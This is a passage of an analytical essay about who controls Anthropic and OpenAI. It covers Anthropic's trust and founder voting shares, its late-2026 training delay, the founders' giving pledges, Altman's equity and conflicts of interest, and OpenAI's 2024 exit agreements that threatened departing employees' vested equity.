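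If Moreau holds one of the three seats that the Trust does not fill, the trustees have no direct power over her. They cannot vote in the election for that seat, and the founders can re-elect her even if every other shareholder objects.

If Moreau holds one of the Trust's four seats, the trustees can remove her and elect someone else, and the founders' 50.1% share does not count in that election. But the trustees should choose her successor before removing her. With her seat empty, the board would split three against three, and under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei would have broken the tie. Removing Moreau without replacing her could therefore have made the release more likely.

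The founders may still be able to counter the Trust. Anthropic says only that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and it gave employees Class E shares to vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trustees can therefore count on replacing Moreau only if either the founders or the employees support them or at least stay neutral.

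It is hard to guess which side the employees would take. Many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and might trust the trustees' judgement. But they also own ordinary shares, which would probably lose value if Anthropic delayed an important model. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares, so those who did so in protest would lose their vote.

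If the employees did not intervene, the new director would take Moreau's seat, and the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three. The trustees could not order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. But their four directors could delay the model or dismiss Amodei. These directors would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in November 2023, with a legal majority and a staff who might refuse to accept the decision.

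There is a reasonable case for letting founders and employees overrule the Trust. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and somebody ought to be able to stop them. Employees know the technology better than most shareholders and don't all think alike. But the founders and employees share a strong interest in the value of their stock. The override is therefore most likely to succeed when safety would cost both groups a lot of money, which is when the Trust is most needed.

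### Keeping a vote with 2% of the shares

A founder can give away or sell 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still have a say in the Class F share. A founder who held 240 million shares at the listing would need to keep 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offering price of $83. If all seven founders kept only this minimum, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general votes.

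The 2% rule makes it easier for the founders to keep their pledges to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If each founder had to keep half of their shares to retain a vote, fulfilling the pledge would mean losing that vote, and a founder who thought their own control was essential to safety would have a reason to break the pledge. The rule removes that conflict, which is sensible if the pledges are sincere.

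The founders' pledges to give away wealth, like Altman's lack of equity, are little evidence about any desire for power. A founder who cared little about money but wanted to run the most important company in the world could give away nearly everything without losing any votes.

The rule also separates the founders' votes from the financial consequences of using them. A founder who has kept 2% of their shares loses little if the share price falls by half. This could make it easier for founders to delay a dangerous model, but also to pursue a personal project at other people's expense.

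### Protecting the mission or the founders?

Anthropic argues that without the Class F share, investors would push it to move too fast. According to KSL, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing. In a letter to investors that Vonk describes, the founders say that Claude will stay free of advertising and that Anthropic may go more slowly than it could to make its systems safer, even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A fund that bought a large stake in an ordinary company could campaign to overturn such policies, but at Anthropic it would lose every vote.

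However, the Class F share mostly protects the founders themselves, because the Trust could already stop such a fund from taking over the board. Without the share, the public would have elected three of the seven directors, and the Trust's four could have outvoted them.

The 2023 failsafe let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without its consent. If the founders had no special votes, new investors might eventually have collected enough shares to do this. On any vote in which the Class F share counts, outsiders cannot hold more than 49.9%. The founders' share therefore probably makes the Trust safer from investors, the threat that critics worried about in 2024. It also makes the Trust more dependent on the founders, the people it would most need to restrain if their motives were bad.

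An insincere founder would also have been glad to accept the Class F share. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 15 of the 31 technology companies. Ritter also found that technology companies with such structures had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so founders have little reason to fear that extra votes will drive investors away. Founders ask for these votes whether or not they say they want to save the world, so the request is very weak evidence of either sincerity or greed.

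Some details count slightly in Anthropic's favour. Someone who wanted personal power would probably not share the votes equally with six colleagues, let the public decide when they disagree, or accept that the share disappears when most of them have left. Other details count against it. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, though it could have chosen only outsiders without weakening the mission. Rijo also found among the exhibits that Dario Amodei holds two irrevocable proxies, which let him vote the shares of two charities that own Anthropic stock.

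Investors can still put pressure on the board under this structure. Amazon and Google have no votes, but Anthropic needs their money and computing power. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, although Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. If the board delayed a profitable model, Anthropic could miss the targets and not receive the money. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem with Microsoft, which had no seat on their board.

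### The Trust's record

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic can say no when money and the mission conflict. Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the Trust said no, whether by removing a director, rejecting a candidate management wanted or forcing Anthropic to change a decision about a model.

Outsiders might not hear about a disagreement, because the Trust does not have to file public reports. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and describes it as able to stop company decisions. Under the charter that loops read, however, Anthropic has to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the Trust would then have to act through the directors it had elected. A private warning from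 those directors may be enough to make management drop a plan without outsiders knowing.

We would also expect a quiet record if the trustees had agreed with management all along, or if they were too busy or too deferential to argue. The long vacancies fit the last of these explanations best. But the Trust had a board majority for only about a month before the listing, so it has hardly had a chance to use its full power.

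Some scholars would prefer the Trust not to intervene. Fried and Reiter argue, in a paper described by Fortune (2026), that people appointed to guard a company's mission can damage both the investors and the mission. Their example is OpenAI, where most of the directors who voted to remove Altman lost their seats and leading researchers who worried about safety later left. This is a useful warning against badly planned interventions, but a weaker argument against having guardians at all, because the OpenAI directors made avoidable mistakes and a company with no guardians would have had nobody to object.

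What the founders did as giving up control became a greater sacrifice is better evidence of their motives than anything in the Trust's original documents. They let the Trust take its majority in April 2026, a month before a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. People who had made the promise in 2021 only to attract recruits would by then have been looking for a way out, and the founders had not taken one. This is moderately good evidence of sincerity, but it became weaker a few months later, when the founders obtained a controlling share and, with their employees, a way to overrule the Trust.

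### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explained that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

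*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect could be this small if researchers keep finding improvements on smaller models during the delay and then put them into the larger one when its training begins. If the estimate is right, the public gained very little extra time, although the security work could still be useful.

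The cost to Anthropic could be larger than this suggests, because customers care about when they can use a new model. Vonk gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced sales by 5% during those weeks, Anthropic would lose roughly $400 million. That is a large loss by normal standards, but Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion from the share sale and a private placement. It may also lose nothing if customers keep paying for the models they already use.

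Anthropic announced the delay after the offering, when investors had already paid and could not vote Amodei out. Announcing it beforehand would have been much riskier, because Anthropic itself sold about 1.1 billion shares and would have lost about $1.1 billion for each dollar off the price. Although Amodei may not have decided by then, and the founders' letter had already warned investors that Anthropic might slow down, taking that risk would have been much better evidence that safety came first.

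Amodei can also end the delay whenever he likes. Security and alignment work has commercial value, since a stolen or badly behaved model would be a disaster for a listed company. The delay was also useful to Amodei because he called in the same essay for laws that would slow the whole industry, and it would be awkward to ask for those while Anthropic was developing models as fast as it could.

Amodei announced two other measures that may cost Anthropic more. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The release pause has no fixed end and could hold back a finished product that customers would pay for. If it lasts for months while competitors launch better models, it will be much stronger evidence of Amodei's motives than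 the training delay is.

Even so, the delay went a little further than some people expected. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the listing documents that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, which is consistent with the lesser-evil claim. Amodei must have thought that Anthropic could delay for six weeks without letting a less careful rival get ahead, and if the delay really loses only 2 or 3 days of progress, he was probably right. It is evidence that he will accept a modest setback for safety when Anthropic's lead is not at risk. Giving up the lead would be a much harder test, and by his own argument he should not do it.

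## What the executives own and what they have promised to give away

Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 lists his pay as about $76,000, far less than a junior engineer at OpenAI earns. Anthropic's seven founders each hold about $20 billion of the company's shares and have promised to give 80% of them away. Both arrangements look like financial sacrifices, but Altman has gone without shares from the start, while the founders still hold nearly all of theirs.

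### Altman's pay and his missing shares

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was "paid enough for health insurance" and had no equity in OpenAI.

The answer left out only a small indirect holding, which Altman has through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called it "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in an interview with Vanity Fair. He gave no figure. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, even a hundredth of one percent of OpenAI would be worth $50 million, so the holding may be worth a lot by most people's standards. It is still very little for someone as rich as Altman, and it probably hasn't influenced many of his decisions.

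Altman said on the All-In podcast in May 2024 that he took no shares because OpenAI needed most of its directors to have no financial interest in it, and he had been happy to be one of them. OpenAI's rules barred directors with a stake from some votes. By taking no shares, Altman gave up money but kept his vote on every question before the board, as someone who wanted influence more than money would also have done.

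The salary tells us even less. Like the one-dollar salaries that some other chief executives take, it costs a very rich person almost nothing.

### The 7% grant that has not happened

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Altman might receive about 7% of OpenAI. At the $150 billion valuation investors were then discussing, the stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion. Altman told employees that talk of a giant stake was "just not true". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company, but had not discussed figures or decided anything.

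The two statements are compatible, because Altman denied a particular plan and Taylor confirmed that the general idea was under discussion. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025 without granting Altman equity, and he confirmed to Vanity Fair a year later that he still had no direct equity.

At the $500 billion valuation, 7% would be worth $35 billion. That makes Altman's lack of shares better evidence now than it was in 2019, when nobody knew whether OpenAI's for-profit arm would ever be worth anything. But we do not know who prevented the grant. Altman may have turned it down, or the directors may have lost interest. Two attorneys general were also checking whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price for its assets, and a gift of several percent of the company to its chief executive would have been very awkward to explain to them. We can infer much about Altman's motives only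 if he turned the grant down himself.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, the public learned that Altman had investments reportedly worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal published a longer investigation in June. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 retold it in *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), whose title calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine. The article is sensational, but it gives figures for some of his largest positions.

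| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | At least $4.1 billion in June 2026 | Non-binding agreement in 2024 to buy electricity |
| Retro Biosciences | Treatments for ageing | $258 million in December 2025 | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | AI chips | No figure, but up more than sixfold in six months | Contract to buy chips |

The Journal identified more than 80 companies in which Altman had invested, and at least ten of them had struck deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. Helion makes up most of the total value. Altman first invested in it in 2015, put in another $375 million in 2021, and chaired its board. A funding round in June 2026 valued Helion at $15.5 billion and roughly doubled the value of Altman's stake, which suggests that Helion also made up most of the $2 billion reported in May.

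Much of this overlap could have an innocent explanation. Somebody who expected in 2015 that AI would become enormously important would also have expected it to need chips and electricity, and Altman bought most of his Helion stake before ChatGPT existed. But an early investment still creates a conflict of interest once the investor runs the customer. Helion has not yet sold any commercial electricity, so even a non-binding promise of future purchases from OpenAI could help it raise money. 新智元 also reports that Altman at one point wanted OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion and dropped the idea after objections inside the company.

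OpenAI's main protection against Altman's conflicts of interest is recusal, in which he stays out of decisions where he has an interest. OpenAI said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and in June the Journal reported that Altman had recused himself from the talks with Helion. Recusal is normal practice and better than nothing, but it is limited because the employees who negotiate in his place know that he has a stake in the other company and decides on their promotions.

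Recusal is even less useful for broad decisions about strategy. Suppose Altman leaves the room whenever OpenAI discusses a contract with Helion or Cerebras, but otherwise argues that OpenAI should double its computing power to stay ahead of less careful rivals. That would require many more chips and much more electricity, so his investments would probably rise in value. The lesser-evil claim supports this kind of expansion, so Altman has a financial reason to believe it even though he owns no OpenAI shares.

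Some of the criticism goes too far. 新智元 reports that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to "related parties", and presents this as part of the same scandal. That category includes large investors such as Microsoft, which sells OpenAI computing power, so the figure gives little indication of how much went to Altman's own companies. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected a stock market listing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. Since OpenAI has put off its listing, investors will have to wait for the detailed disclosures that would separate payments to his companies from payments to investors such as Microsoft.

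### Altman's own account of what he gets

In a June 2023 Bloomberg interview, Altman said it was important that the board could fire him. He also said that he had enough money and wanted an interesting life and some impact on the world, and he admitted to getting "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job.

Altman was blunter in an interview with Vanity Fair published in October 2026. Dina reports that he now thinks not taking equity was a mistake, because most people do not think about money as he does, and that he called his lack of equity "this big trust-destroying thing". He said money used to motivate him a great deal and that he still likes nice things but wants no more "stuff". The interviewer asked whether he does the job for power. Altman said that "would be closer to true", then talked about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanting to leave a mark.

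These answers are somewhat credible, because a chief executive who cared only about his image would be unlikely to volunteer that power is a better guess at his motive than most, and what he said in 2026 fits what he said in 2023. They make it more believable that he isn't mainly after money. But he also describes a motive that has little to do with protecting the world from careless developers. Somebody who wants to do the most impactful job in the world has a reason to keep building AI even if the lesser-evil claim is false.

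Altman could also have a practical reason for expressing regret. If his lack of shares destroys trust, giving him some would look like a service to the public. In the same interview he talked about life as a public company, and boards often settle executives' equity before a listing. If OpenAI grants him a large stake in the next year or two, people will reasonably wonder whether he was preparing them for it.

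### Why owning nothing can raise suspicion

Altman's complaint that owning no shares made people trust him less is fairly plausible. Most people roughly understand why a chief executive with shares comes to work. When one says he has none, they look for the real reason, and may imagine something worse than wanting a large fortune. Kennedy's joke came from the same instinct.

There are also better reasons to be suspicious of Altman's lack of a large stake in OpenAI than that it is puzzling. A large shareholder loses money when the company does badly, so other shareholders can at least count on him to avoid stupid risks with it. If OpenAI collapsed, Altman would lose his job and reputation, but he wouldn't lose a fortune in OpenAI stock.

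Altman's outside holdings make this more serious. On the June 2026 figures, he owns about a quarter of Helion. Suppose OpenAI pays Helion $100 million more than its electricity is worth, and each company's value changes by that amount. If Altman owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose $7 million on those shares and gain about $26 million on his Helion shares, a net gain of about $19 million. With no stake in OpenAI, he would keep the whole $26 million. Owning no OpenAI shares is supposed to remove a conflict of interest, but it makes this one slightly worse. Nobody has shown that OpenAI has overpaid any of his companies.

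On the other hand, a chief executive without shares finds it easier to let the price fall. When Vanity Fair asked what would happen if a listed OpenAI missed its profit targets, Altman answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." A chief executive with $35 billion in OpenAI stock might say the same but would find it much harder to act on it. The public is probably better off with a chief executive who has no shares if the main danger is that OpenAI will rush out an unsafe model to please investors, but this offers little protection if the main danger is that Altman will use OpenAI for his own purposes.

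### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic's founders took shares, as start-up founders normally do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports their holdings from the listing documents. These range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown. A holding of 240 million shares was worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83.

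Salaries hardly matter next to that. The Business Index's *Anthropic's Amodei Earned $18 Million but Pledged 80% of His Stake* (2026) puts Dario Amodei's pay at $18 million, which is more than 200 times Altman's but less than a thousandth of the value of Amodei's shares.

Amodei publicised the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, where he argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars by then, so the founders had a good idea of how much money they were promising, unlike people who pledge the proceeds of a company that will probably fail.

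At $83 a share, the 80% of a typical founder's holding that is pledged is worth $15.9 billion, and the remaining 20% is worth $4 billion. The seven founders' pledges total about $112 billion. The shares later began public trading at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) calculates that each founder lost about $7 billion on paper between those two prices, more than the value of the shares any of them plans to keep.

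Because of tax, keeping the pledge would cost a founder less than $15.9 billion. The founders paid almost nothing for most of these shares, and a rich Californian who sells them owes state and federal taxes of up to about 37% on the gain, so selling $15.9 billion of stock would leave around $10 billion to spend. Giving the shares to a charity avoids the tax and usually brings a deduction, which reduces the sacrifice to somewhat less than $10 billion. That is still a huge amount, even for someone with another $4 billion.

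### "Voluntary, revocable"

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents repeat the pledge and describe it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledge is not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Under the 2% rule, they could give away everything they have pledged without losing their say over the company.

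The wording may partly reflect lawyers' caution. A company selling shares doesn't want buyers to sue because a founder gave away less than expected or gave at a different time. But the wording is also accurate, because any founder can drop the pledge without breaking a contract or asking anyone's permission.

Anthropic's founders did have other options. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. Their spokesperson said that in 2025 they had moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from it (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This was easier for them because they already had a fortune from Facebook, but the founders could have transferred half their shares on the same terms and still had several billion dollars each.

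A founder could have given away shares through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, and still taken ten years to choose causes. The donor gives up the shares permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later. One objection to giving now is that nobody can sensibly choose causes for $112 billion in a hurry, especially if AI is about to change which problems matter most. That is a good reason to delay the grants but a weaker reason to delay giving up the shares.

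### Shares sold and shares given

Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. Together they sold 23,648,646 shares, which is the number Anthropic gives for all sales by existing stockholders, so no other existing stockholder sold shares in the offering. The founders received $1.96 billion in total, less than 2% of the nearly $120 billion that *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports for the offering and the accompanying private sale.

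In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) thought the sales looked bad because ordinary investors lost money while the founders got rich, but conceded that nobody can determine the founders' motives. The complaint about timing seems unfair. The founders sold to the banks at a price fixed before trading opened, and the first proposed price range would have paid them about $250 million each. They also kept 98.6% of their shares, and people who expected a crash would have sold more. A better complaint is that each founder received $280 million, enough to be rich for life whatever happens to Anthropic, before making most of their charitable donations. If the 80% pledge applies to these shares, $224 million of each founder's proceeds should go to good causes.

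Amodei had already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds by the end of September, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price they were worth about $380 million, more than the shares he sold. He cannot take them back, so the gift is a real sacrifice, though it is only a little over 2% of what he has pledged.

There is no comparable figure for the other six founders, though they may also have given shares away. Amodei's gift appears in the ownership table because he still votes the shares, whereas shares that a founder gave away outright would not be listed. McCandlish has about 10 million fewer shares than most of the others, which could be due to gifts, earlier sales or a smaller original grant.

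The founders cannot do much more yet because a lockup, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, covers most of their shares for up to a year. About 29% should be released around May 2027. That would be nearly 70 million shares per founder, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price. The release will be the first large test of the pledge, because very few insincere people would move most of those shares to charity that summer.

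### Could the pledge make the founders less careful?

The pledge reduces what each founder personally gains from a higher share price, but they still have a strong reason to want one. If releasing a model early added $10 to Anthropic's share price, a founder with 240 million shares would gain $2.4 billion, keeping $480 million and giving $1.92 billion to charity.

The pledge cuts a greedy founder's temptation to release the model by four-fifths, provided the founder intends to keep it. It reduces a generous founder's temptation much less, because the donated money could do so much good. Charity evaluators have roughly estimated that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, $1.92 billion could save more than 380,000 people, though the real number would be lower because charities would run out of such cheap opportunities. The generous founder therefore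 has a strong moral reason to release the model as well as a selfish one, and may find the moral reason harder to resist than greed.

A founder may therefore fully intend to keep the pledge and still underestimate the danger of a profitable model. The OpenAI Foundation could make the same mistake.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Separately from its executives' pledges, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it. These made up 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. The board could first do so at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic says the fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including workers whom AI has harmed.

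Shareholders as a whole pay for this, and the founders own about a tenth of the company. Once the fund gives all its shares away, each founder's holding will be worth roughly $1 billion less than it would have been. If the founders keep their pledges, $800 million of that would have gone to charity anyway, so the fund costs each of them personally about $200 million, or 1% of what they own. The fund has also brought the company a good deal of favourable attention.

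The fund has not given anything away yet, and Anthropic has not announced a timetable. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, so it still controls the shares. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will run the fund. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a future board could shrink the fund or spend it on projects that mainly help Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected against such changes because it is a charity overseen by two attorneys general.

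The timing of Anthropic's pledge suggests a motive besides generosity. Anthropic announced it while preparing for a record listing and facing an increasingly negative public reaction to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). A company in that position has good commercial reasons to share some of the proceeds. Another gift may have a political side. Pollard reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children. The programme may do some good, but few people would choose it first as a way to address AI's worst problems.

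Recruiting also explains part of the giving. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme, in which the company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. People who join because of the programme would rather not work for founders who keep everything. The programme also makes the founders' pledge somewhat more credible, since backing out would be embarrassing in front of thousands of colleagues who had given their own shares.

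### How well billionaires keep their promises

The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is not legally binding. Altman signed it with his husband, Oliver Mulherin, in May 2024, so he too has promised to give away most of his wealth, presumably including most of the value of his stake in Helion.

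The signers' record is poor. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the American signers' giving. It judged that 8 of the 22 who had died had kept their word. Among the living couples and individuals who had signed in 2010, it found that only one, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away enough to do so. Many of the rest had become much richer, because their investments grew faster than they gave money away.

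The institute criticizes large fortunes, and its finding about living pledgers is a bit harsh, since they have until their deaths to give. Of the 22 pledgers who have died, 8 (36%) kept their pledge. At that rate, two or three of Anthropic's seven founders would keep theirs, though this is a crude guess from a small group of much older people. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy who talked to Pollard, also finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to feel more urgency because they think the technology is dangerous and transformative.

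There are some reasons to expect the founders to do better. They pledged a specific percentage of a specific asset, so others can more easily notice if they fall short. Some of them were also interested in giving long before they had any money. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, recalls that he and Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan told the story in 2025, when it suited the company's image, but future philanthropists are more likely to have had that conversation than future tycoons.

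### Which is the better evidence?

Altman has already made a sacrifice by going without OpenAI shares for more than seven years. If 7% is a fair guess at the stake he would otherwise have received, he has gone without about $35 billion, and his stake in Helion replaces only about an eighth of that. This is decent evidence that money from OpenAI is not what drives him, but it is weaker than it looks from these figures, because he was already rich, says there is nothing more he wants to buy, and got a full vote on the board in return.

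Anthropic's founders have promised to give away more than they have given so far. If they keep the pledge, each will give up shares worth about $16 billion that they undoubtedly own, so nobody will need to guess the size of the sacrifice. That would be much stronger evidence of their motives than Altman's lack of a grant is of his. For now the pledge is weaker evidence, because an insincere founder could have made the same promise, gained goodwill and recruits from it, and put off giving anything away.

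Altman will remain without shares unless OpenAI's directors vote to give him some, which would be reported worldwide. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, will remain rich unless they act on their pledge. Because the pledge has no deadline, a founder could fail to give the money away without announcing a change of mind, or even having one. The evidence in Altman's favor therefore grows stronger the longer he goes without a grant, while the evidence in the founders' favor grows weaker the longer they keep shares that they are free to sell or give away.

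## OpenAI's threat to cancel departing employees' vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned by staying. OpenAI also required departing employees to keep these terms secret, so the terms are evidence of how its leaders, or at least its lawyers, treated people when they did not expect the public to find out.

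### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", which gave them a share of future profits through holding companies called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't sign, their units were cancelled, and they had to return any money they had received from them since leaving.

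A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and many companies ask departing employees to sign one. But the Aestas agreement called for a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI's lawyers add almost anything to it.

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing employees consisted of a letter, which repeated the 60-day rule, and a contract headed "General Release". Employees who signed the contract agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for true criticism. It also covered statements about OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, so a former employee who had signed could not safely criticise Altman either.

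Employees also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family. If OpenAI established that someone had broken the contract, it could take back their equity and recover its legal costs. In return for signing, employees received only permission to keep the units they had already earned.

Employees had seven days to sign the contract before it became void, although the letter allowed 60 days. Vox, a news site that obtained the documents, reported that OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer. A representative warned one of them that not signing could affect their equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book".

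OpenAI could also make units nearly worthless without cancelling them. Employees could cash out mainly through sales that the company arranged, such as the one that Altman's dismissal put in doubt in 2023. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI choose who could take part, and employees needed OpenAI's consent to transfer their units in any other way. Vox found that when one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that threatened to exclude him from all future sales.

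Vox also reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed, but the agreement is somewhat narrower. Apart from a few technical cases, it required OpenAI either to have "Cause" or to determine in good faith that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. That still gave OpenAI broad discretion, because a well-informed public critic's membership could easily count as adverse.

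### What a refusal could cost

Suppose an engineer called Hanne receives units worth $2 million, which vest over four years. She leaves after three years with $1.5 million vested, and loses the other $500,000 whether or not she signs the exit agreement. If she refuses to sign, OpenAI can cancel the $1.5 million as well. If it only excludes her from share sales, she keeps the vested units but may be unable to turn any of them into cash for years.

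If Hanne signs, the amount she could lose by criticizing OpenAI grows with the company's value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025. If her units had risen in proportion, they would have been worth about $8.7 million, and she could have lost all of it by giving one critical interview. The true figure would be lower because OpenAI also sold new stakes to investors.

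Most departing employees signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused OpenAI's terms because he wanted to remain free to criticise it. He estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been about 85% of his family's net worth. He may have hoped for some influence or recognition in return, but few people would give up most of their wealth for that, and he had no good reason to expect OpenAI to back down. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that his concern about OpenAI was sincere. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay.

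### The week in which OpenAI gave way

Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) on 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI. The article described the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

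Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said OpenAI was already correcting the papers and invited worried former employees to contact him.

His statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is probably true. Even Kokotajlo's 60 days had probably not run out by then. But a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone signs because of it, so the lack of cancellations does not show that the clause was harmless.

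Vox published its second report on 22 May, with documents that bore the names of four executives.

| Document | What it did | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Cancelled vested units without a release; let OpenAI choose who could join share sales | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel |
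| General Release, 2024 | Banned criticism, imposed secrecy and let OpenAI recover equity after a breach | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap faced questions from staff the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Kwon told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

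On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A mutual provision would also have barred OpenAI from criticising the employee.

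OpenAI conceded more each time outsiders learned more. Kwon said his team had known about the problem for about a month. That was long enough to write to everyone affected, but OpenAI did so only after two damaging news reports. This suggests that publicity influenced the timing more than remorse did, although companies often move slowly when lawyers have to approve their statements.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

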